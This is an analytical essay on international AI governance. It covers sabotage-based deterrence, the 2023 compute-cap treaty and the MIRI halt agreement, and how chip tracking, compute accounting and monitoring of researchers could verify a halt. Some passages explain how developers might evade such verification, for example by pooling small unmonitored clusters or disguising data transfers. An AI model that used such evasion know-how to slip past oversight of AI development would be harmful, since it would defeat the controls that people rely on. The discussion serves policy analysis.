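Tan's model does not include sabotage, but it is easy to add in a simple form. Suppose that each state can stop the other's project with probability m after the other has spent I, and that a successful attack ends the race. Deploying first is then better than waiting when V exceeds I/((1 − m)π). The catastrophe term still cancels out, because sabotage reduces the probability of catastrophe by the same amount whichever state is building the system.

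With I at 10, D at 100 and π at 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Minimum prize if the rival will go ahead | Minimum prize if the rival will wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 50% | 40 | 140 |
| 75% | 80 | 180 |
| 90% | 200 | 300 |

Sabotage makes racing less attractive, but the gap between the two thresholds stays at 100. A prize of 60 was enough to start a race without sabotage, but it is not enough if sabotage works more than two times in three. Deterring a race for a prize of 1,000 would require sabotage to work more than 98 per cent of the time. This illustrates MIRI's objection that if leaders think superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, sabotage that is merely likely to work won't deter them.

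Punishment could make up for unreliable sabotage. Suppose sabotage works half the time, and attacks on the deploying state's other assets do it a further 20 in damage whether or not the sabotage works. The threshold in a race then rises from 40 to 120, but the state that is attacked can retaliate. Tan proposed a more peaceful version, in which a developer posts a large sum of money and forfeits it if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. Both penalties work because they fall only on whoever deploys, so they do not cancel out.

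The size of the catastrophe, D, does affect the saboteur's decision. In the example, a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 50. An attack with an even chance of success would reduce that expected loss by 25, so it is worthwhile if the attacker expects to lose less than 25 by carrying it out. If D doubles, that threshold rises to 50. A greater danger therefore makes the threat more believable, and a racing state that understands this has more reason to stop. Credible sabotage can indirectly restore some of the caution that Tan found missing. The same calculation gives a frightened government a reason to choose more violent attacks.

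Tan found that sharing the prize could raise the threshold without any threat of sabotage. With the same numbers, guaranteeing the loser about 45 per cent of the prize would raise it from 20 to 220, the best level for the two states together. Under MAIM, states would not negotiate over sharing until much later. Tan also thought that monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI but could destabilise its final stage, when a state that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. The option of sabotage would give that state something less dangerous to try first, if it trusted the attack to work.

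### Preventive war and what leaders believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state seemed more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

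This finding weakens MAIM's forecast that the lagging state would do most of the attacking. One possible reason for the difference is that a state with a monopoly would be more confident of winning. The finding also exposes a problem with the recommendation that governments prepare cyberweapons and plans to stop a bid for dominance. These would be equally useful to a leading state that wanted to stop everyone else from catching up, and that state could even describe its attacks as deterrence.

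Much depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI took the RAND research to show that AGI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and asked whether experts should therefore explain the technology's importance to governments. MAIM's threats are believable only if leaders think superintelligence could bring dominance, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about the race among the policies that would support MAIM. But the same belief also makes a preventive attack tempting. *Against racing to AGI* says the danger is greatest when a rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination, a form of the commitment problem.

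Mazarr thought the belief itself was probably wrong. He expected superintelligence to emerge through a long series of small advances that reached some fields much sooner than others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and factories would need time to make new products, so no single moment would offer one state complete control. He also noted that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

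The AI Futures Project's forecasts are evidence against the slow transition that Mazarr expected, but they do not refute his point that armies and industries need time to turn new ideas into power. Governments could still disagree about whether the speed of the transition or this delay matters more, and a frightened government might attack even if Mazarr were right.

### Attacks on weak evidence

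Under MAIM, a government would have to decide whether a rival's project was dangerous enough to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible errors. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service, or they might overlook a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first.

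Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they reveal little about advances in algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than leading American models cost. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some laboratories divide their work among several sites.

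When threats are rare, even a good intelligence service can make mostly false accusations. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI facilities, one of which is secretly attempting a recursion, and the service correctly identifies a dangerous facility 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuses a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. On average, it will make about five false accusations and 0.9 correct ones, so only about 15 per cent of its accusations will be true.

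A government might attack a facility even if it is probably harmless. If failing to stop a real bid for dominance would be 10 times as bad as attacking a harmless facility, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of a real bid is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A government could then rationally act on every accusation with a 15 per cent chance of being true, and still be wrong about most of them. These figures are invented for illustration.

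Fear of sabotage could itself provoke attacks. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage Mazarr later quoted.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They proposed talks, verification and an agreed escalation ladder to reduce these dangers. This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM creates suspicion between rivals, but a weaker one to the claim that MAIM makes the suspicion more dangerous. Governments that have prepared attacks and announced when they would use them can act on a false alarm much faster than governments that have not.

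Inspections would help, but MIRI considered the plan for obtaining them circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could demand inspections by threatening to sabotage its rival's projects. But without inspections, the state might not know which projects crossed the red line, and so which ones it could justifiably threaten. It could instead threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but its rival would probably regard this as blackmail and might distrust any inspectors who followed.

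Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that states might begin with what they already learn from espionage and demand more access in stages. This seems possible while projects remain large and poorly protected. But it would make the early years of the standoff especially dangerous, because states would then have their worst intelligence about each other's projects.

### Reasons to hide and harden

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to conceal its progress. AI Frontiers suggests that such a state might spread false information to make its projects look less advanced than they are. If its rival discovered the deception, the rival would no longer trust even honest reassurances.

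Under MAIM, states would leave their projects visible and vulnerable, but some of its critics recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that attacks would be pointless anyway. It would keep investing in AI, watch foreign programmes closely and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommended making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

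Resilience would protect a country from mistaken attacks. It would also make it much harder for outsiders to stop a project that was about to lose control of its AI. Mazarr expected gradual dangers rather than a sudden leap, so he could accept this drawback more easily than Hendrycks could.

The move from exposed data centres to protected ones could be especially dangerous. Suppose China believed it had a 70 per cent chance of disabling American frontier projects this year but only a 20 per cent chance once the United States had finished moving them underground. China would have a reason to attack before construction was complete, even if it thought superintelligence was still several years away. This would be true even if the United States was building the shelters only for defence.

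## Draft treaties that cap training compute and halt progress

Instead of threatening sabotage, a state could persuade its rivals to accept the early limits that MIRI preferred. Two draft treaties of this kind would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's, and neither sets an end date.

### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti and Wasil published the first draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, in November 2023, a month after the MAGIC proposal. Their "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" sets two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show they were following safeguards such as outside audits, information security and formal risk assessments. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban all military and civilian development, possession and use. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence,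 regardless of how little compute they needed.

Taken literally, the ban on possession and use would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, because the draft has no exception for existing models. The draft is vaguer about institutions. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the main threshold, but the draft gives no voting rule. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to verify compliance, study powerful systems and adjust the limits. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state had an AI industry, and members could leave with six months' notice. A commenter in *International treaty for global compute caps* noted that states would have to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the draft never defines.

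The treaty omits the exemption for MAGIC that its companion policy paper, *Taking control*, had suggested. But it keeps part of the idea by letting the future agency lift the moratorium once the agency has "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would gather and judge the evidence, and perhaps build the system too. The same combination of roles makes MAGIC hard to check.

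### Training limits in the MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025, is far more detailed. Its fifteen articles specify much of what Maas and Villalobos had found vague in earlier proposals, though Scher and colleagues call the numbers best guesses. They published a conference version in July 2026.

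The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and governments would not have to prove what a developer intended. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained.

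| Size of the run | Training a new model from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The upper limit was already slightly below the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. By then, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues saw no way to stop people from using these, so the agreement allows their continued use. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP on further training would make it harder to make them much more capable. However, the draft does not explain how to count successive runs on the same model.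 A developer might try to do a hundred runs, each just below the lower limit, so a real treaty would probably need a cumulative limit.

Letting old models run is safe only if they are fairly weak. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing systems could clearly do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive. The case for leaving existing models alone was much weaker by November 2026, when the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

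For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute it would use. In every member state, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. A well-funded university laboratory in Brazil, for example, would need both signatures to train on 16 H100s for about a week, which is enough to reach 10^22 FLOP. The agreement's technical body could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's behaviour was worrying.

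These runs could use only techniques on an official whitelist. Banning particular methods instead would give developers a reason to invent others. Under a whitelist, every new method would be illegal at this scale until the technical body approved it, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

The technical body could also make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions would let useful work continue, but they depend on distinguishing narrow systems from general ones, which is difficult if the best medical model is a general-purpose model with some extra training.

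### Research that would become illegal

A compute cap alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that first took 10^24 FLOP to train would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. After ten years, a cluster of 16 H100s could match the original run in about 18 minutes instead of two years.

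The agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs
- ways of training across scattered sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would divide this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish.

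Lowering the compute limit every year would be a less drastic response, but efficiency improves unevenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. An improvement of that size could make the limit obsolete before governments could change it. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would barely constrain it.

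Scher and colleagues admitted that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They pointed to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Secrecy would also be harder to impose on AI, because researchers around the world already know and openly discuss the main methods.

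The restrictions could also block work that their supporters want. The techniques that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele studied for pooling Europe's chips might count as forbidden distributed training. Alignment research would remain legal, but some of it also makes models more capable. For example, training models to follow instructions made them both better behaved and much more useful. Officials would have to decide which projects to allow, and they could weaken the halt by approving work that advances capabilities or prolong it by blocking useful alignment research.

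### How a halt changes the race

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race as a coordination problem, which the agreement addresses mainly through enforcement. It combines clear limits with inspections and penalties, and members could use force as a last resort. In the earlier race game, these measures lower q, the chance that a secret dash succeeds.

It also eases the commitment problem that Fearon described, because neither side builds the system that would shift power in its favour.

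A halt also makes distribution easier, since members would not have to divide the profits from a superintelligence or the votes over it. It would affect the United States and China differently, though. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the United States would give up its technological lead. But American companies would keep the best existing models, while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones large enough to match them. Negotiators from each country could plausibly complain that the agreement favoured the other side.

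David Abecassis, one of the drafters, has compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former enemies facing an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues thought that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should persuade them. In the race game, a government that put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent still preferred to dash, but losing control in that game meant a payoff of zero. If a government counts it as a loss of more than 15 a year, restraint becomes the better choice, provided its rival also stops. Leaders who agree on the risk could therefore disagree about the treaty if some see losing control as losing a competition and others see it as everyone's death.

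### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus. Either government could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, maintain the whitelist and supervise research. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term and could recall them early.

An earlier MIRI version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave other countries much more influence.

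| | 2023 treaty | Draft published with the 2025 book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Yearly meeting, with no stated voting rule | Conference of all members and a 15-seat council, mostly by majority | United States and China by consensus |
| Medium-sized runs | Developers show safeguards from 10^21 FLOP | Agency reviews reports from 10^22, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing from 10^22 |
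| Urgent changes | No special procedure | Last 30 days unless the council approves by majority | Last 30 days unless both governments approve |
| Exceptions to the main cap | None | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, subject to either government's veto |

In the 15-seat council, the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have had one vote each and no veto. Eight members could have outvoted the United States and China. According to the notes to that draft, governments might not trust an international organisation with so much authority, and a narrow deal between the two leading powers was an alternative. Scher and colleagues chose that alternative in November, arguing that no agreement could work without both countries and that a small council could adapt more quickly.

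A small council can also become deadlocked. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues saw the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. It prevents one government from raising the training limit alone, but it also lets either government block a reduction, which matters if algorithms keep improving despite the research ban. If the ban failed completely, after three years of deadlock a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

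The vetoes could also become bargaining tools in unrelated disputes. China could withhold approval for American medical models until Washington lifted a tariff, and the United States could do the same to Chinese models. Fear of retaliation might deter both sides from doing this, but it would not protect a third country caught in the dispute.

Other members could join the Council's discussions if invited, recommend amendments that the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Amendments would bind every member as soon as the two governments agreed, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues expected the Council to admit other powerful states eventually, although MIRI later wrote that it would consist of the two governments "initially and perhaps ultimately".

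The main incentive for other countries to join is that only members could buy AI chips freely or own large clusters of them. The Council could also offer them security guarantees, or impose sanctions if they refused. A small country that feared losing control of AI might accept gladly, since it could not stop an American or Chinese project by itself. A country that cared more about developing its own technology would have to choose between permanent supervision by two rivals and exclusion from the market.

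Taiwan's position is the most awkward. Its disputed status makes membership difficult, but its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues proposed an arrangement like the one Taiwan has for nuclear controls. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would give Taiwan no vote on rules that China could veto.

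The draft would also need an exception for Taiwan's factories. Under its terms, members would by default refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement, which, applied literally, would cut TSMC off from new machines. Treating Taiwan as a member would not fully solve the problem, because even sales between members require the Council's consensus, and Beijing could block them.

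### Joining in stages and leaving

Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketched one possible path, without dates:

1. The United States and China promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year and warn each other before major training runs.
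3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The same MIRI team had suggested a similar order in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which favours building an "Off Switch" (the technical and legal means to restrict AI) before an internationally coordinated halt. Starting with modest steps would let the two governments gain some trust before giving up anything important. But the first three stages do not limit training, so models would keep improving and chips would keep spreading. The staged path is more realistic than an immediate halt, but less safe by the reasoning of Scher and colleagues, who argued against waiting to pause.

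The agreement would have unlimited duration. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a condition also found in the 2023 draft and in older arms control treaties. A new provision would require the departing state to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places under Council-approved control, or disable them. Other members could still act against it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Under the 2023 draft, a state could have left after six months, kept all its chips and started training immediately.

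Strict exit terms make a halt more reliable, but they also make joining riskier. A government unsure whether the agreement would treat it fairly would have to consider that it could lose its AI industry if it later withdrew. The terms are also easier to impose on a middle power than on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggested that the two countries could install switches allowing each to shut down the other's clusters permanently, but did not include this in the agreement.

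### How long the halt might last

Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so Scher and colleagues wanted a halt agreement that could last for decades if necessary. They thought a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but might also be too short. Governments would also need time to deal with other problems, including mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

Less ambitious plans would gain much less time. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said racing to stay ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

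They suggested several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success, and experts would need to agree that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a globally monitored project would have to carry out further development cautiously. The 2026 version by Scher and colleagues also cites a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that superintelligence should remain illegal until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

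The articles of the agreement include none of these conditions. They set no test for ending the halt and name no body to apply one. The two governments would have to agree to change the rules, so either could prolong the halt alone. A government that was behind in AI could feign doubts about safety, as it could with a veto in MAGIC. The evidence would always be incomplete in any case, because researchers could test their methods only on weaker systems. The globally monitored project would then face the same disputes over control as MAGIC.

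A fixed end date would avoid some of this but would create a worse problem. In the race game, fear of losing future cooperation keeps states from cheating. If both know which year is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in that year. Since each can foresee this, they also have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An open-ended halt prevents this, at least until alignment research comes close to meeting the conditions and both sides start preparing for the race that might follow.

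Longer halts also allow more time for someone to break them. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a secret project, or one outside the agreement, builds superintelligence, the chance is about 10 per cent over five years and about 45 per cent over 30 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A halt lasting decades is therefore a good plan only if enforcement is extremely reliable or alignment research makes steady progress in the meantime.

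### Authoritarianism, lost benefits and automated research

Some of the powers needed for a halt would be useful to an authoritarian government. Officials would know where the large AI clusters were, inspect training data and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accepted this danger but argued that the current path is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. They added that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some research, and that narrow legal authority and transparency could limit abuse.

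This reply is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for people who think it is distant or impossible, because they see the surveillance as a harm that prevents no comparable danger. It also compares the agreement only with an unregulated race. A treaty with the same limits and a broader council would prevent the same concentration of power in a company without giving two governments a veto over everyone else's research. The halt also would not stop governments from using existing models for censorship or surveillance.

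Scher and colleagues also accepted that a halt would sacrifice useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They tried to reduce the loss by letting people keep using existing models and by encouraging narrow research in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. They considered destroying all AI chips, which would give the world much more warning of a violation, but thought monitoring could work without giving up so much. They doubted that society could rely on building defences and adapting, as Mazarr recommended, because some new technologies may favour the attacker, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may act before the defences are ready.

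The strength of that argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers only objections from people who take loss of control seriously, and starts from the premise that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows AI down. People who reject that premise see even a small loss of medical progress as too much to give up. Even those who accept it could prefer a shorter halt, since each year of delay also means deaths that better AI might have prevented.

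The most direct challenge to a long halt is the hope that AI itself will quickly solve alignment. OpenAI once had a team for automating alignment research, and Anthropic has made it a major focus. Scher and colleagues agreed that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they had been, but called it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do this research might not be good enough to solve the hardest problems, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need either a system that was already aligned or a reliable way to get honest work from one that wasn't.

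The agreement would let existing models keep running, and researchers could use them for permitted alignment work. If the halt began later, researchers would have more capable AI assistants, but those assistants would also be better at forbidden research, and governments would find it harder to tell which kind of work the assistants were doing.

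## Checking and enforcing a halt

A government that stopped training large models under the MIRI agreement would want evidence that its rivals had stopped too. Scher and colleagues based most of their checks on hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas ideas leave few physical traces. Members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring and check what those chips were doing. They would also watch the people able to do restricted research, since a better training method could make a small cluster dangerous.

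### Finding old chips and tracking new ones

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines and substations that supply them are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They were unsure about sites with 1,000, and expected clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. For example, sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about 11 kilowatts.

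To find smaller clusters, governments would require owners to report their chips and manufacturers to hand over sales records, and officials would interview the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors would spot-check the results and visit buildings with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters that might conceal computers. All these methods exist today. They work least well against a government that hides its own chips, because its officials would run the search. Such a government might also have chips that appear in no reliable sales record. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

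New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and two or three companies supply most of their memory. Inspectors would track each chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. China has its own growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

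If governments tracked only new chips, the chips that developers used to train today's frontier models would go unmonitored. The unmonitored share of computing power would shrink quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the chips sold in the first two years of tracking would provide 84 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold. But Scher and colleagues pointed out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

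### What sixteen chips can do

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. Real clusters never reach full speed, but an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a cluster working at half its full 8-bit speed would take the same time.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
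|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The target dates come from a timetable that Scher and colleagues attached to their draft. A cluster of 100 or 1,000 chips would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish one run at the cap. But the agreement's articles give governments only 120 days to find every covered cluster, which looks unrealistic when the timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

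The 16-chip limit is therefore much better at preventing banned large runs than at preventing unapproved medium-sized ones. An unmonitored laboratory could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in just over a week, probably unnoticed, but it would have to keep the project secret for two years to reach the banned size on the same chips.

### Small clusters working together

Twenty-four clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $12 million. If slow connections between the sites halved efficiency, the run would take two months. The agreement would treat the 24 sites as a single illegal cluster, because chips that work together over a network count as one. But no single site would be large enough to need declaring, so inspectors would have to discover the link between the sites.

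A developer could avoid detection by dividing a training run among several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to money laundering, in which criminals divide a large sum into deposits too small for banks to report. The paper also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governments could control it only by controlling all such computing. This claim is too strong while frontier training still needs specialised chips that only a few companies make. But if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, according to the same paper.

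*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the 16-chip limit, though a lower chip limit would mean inspecting many more small laboratories and companies. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for such projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advised governments to concentrate on tracking chips rather than finding secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one.

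Pooling small clusters is much less useful for very large runs. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, a developer would need 24,000 clusters of 16 chips and would struggle to keep so many sites secret. Small clusters become more dangerous if better algorithms make such large runs unnecessary.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out whether someone is using them to train a new model or to run an existing one. Scher and Thiergart found that most methods for doing this would need years of research before inspectors could use them.

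| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | People count the chips and make sure that none leave | Could begin immediately |
| Bandwidth limits | Slow connections between groups of chips allow them to run models but not to train large ones together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating declared work | Inspectors rerun a sample of a data centre's recorded tasks and compare the results | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
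| Remote location checks | The time a chip takes to answer several servers shows roughly where it is | Needs chips with better protection against tampering |
| Secure add-on processors | A sealed device checks a chip's activity without revealing its data | One version might take up to two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips |

Bandwidth limits look most useful in the near term. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model mainly need to send out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre, and would not need to see any code. The limits would work less well if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

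Repeating declared work is part of a broader method called compute accounting. A data centre's operator records what its chips have done, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. In a large data centre, the operator would have to account for nearly all the chip time. A run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million hours available in a month. Its operator would need to account for 96 per cent of them to rule out a single such run, or 99.6 per cent with 100,000 chips. Unexplained hours from different months could also add up to a forbidden run.

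If no method gave enough assurance, the agreement would require operators to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Governments could therefore begin a halt before better verification technology was ready, but they would temporarily lose many useful AI services.

### Watching the people who do the research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is secretly improving AI methods. These checks are necessary because the chip limits would miss much of this work. The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a study cited in the paper found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s.

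Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting new methods when researchers tried to use them. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers need bigger runs to test them. If those runs took place on monitored chips, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. A state with a large secret data centre could avoid this check, and Scher considered such data centres the hardest problem.

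The best methods for finding a secret project are also among the easiest to introduce. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview researchers and use their existing intelligence agencies. America's Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so it seems feasible to monitor many of them.

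Watching people will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. Scher noted that a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the experts' work, after which it needs only chips. Inspectors could scan what monitored models were doing, or allow chips to run only approved models. But users might disguise their requests, and nobody can yet reliably prove that a model is unable to do AI research.

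### How better algorithms weaken the cap

If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what took 10^24 × r^t FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold yearly gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, of about 2.8, three and four times a year. The first is equivalent to halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months.

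The table compares those rates with an invented one of ten times a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 did | Time for 16 H100s to match the original capped run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 | 27 days |
| 4 times | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 | 11 days |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 2 | 18 hours |

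The research ban is supposed to slow this erosion. Scher guessed informally that it would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 42 years at the 10 per cent level, instead of about four. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers might pursue the most promising ideas and use AI to do much of the work.

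A ban on better algorithms would also have to cover better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments went no higher than 10^19 FLOP, so the balance may differ at larger scales. The draft agreement's definition of training methods includes selecting and creating data, but Scher found that data improvements could be hard to detect and that the tools for checking them were not ready.

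### Whether the threefold rate still holds

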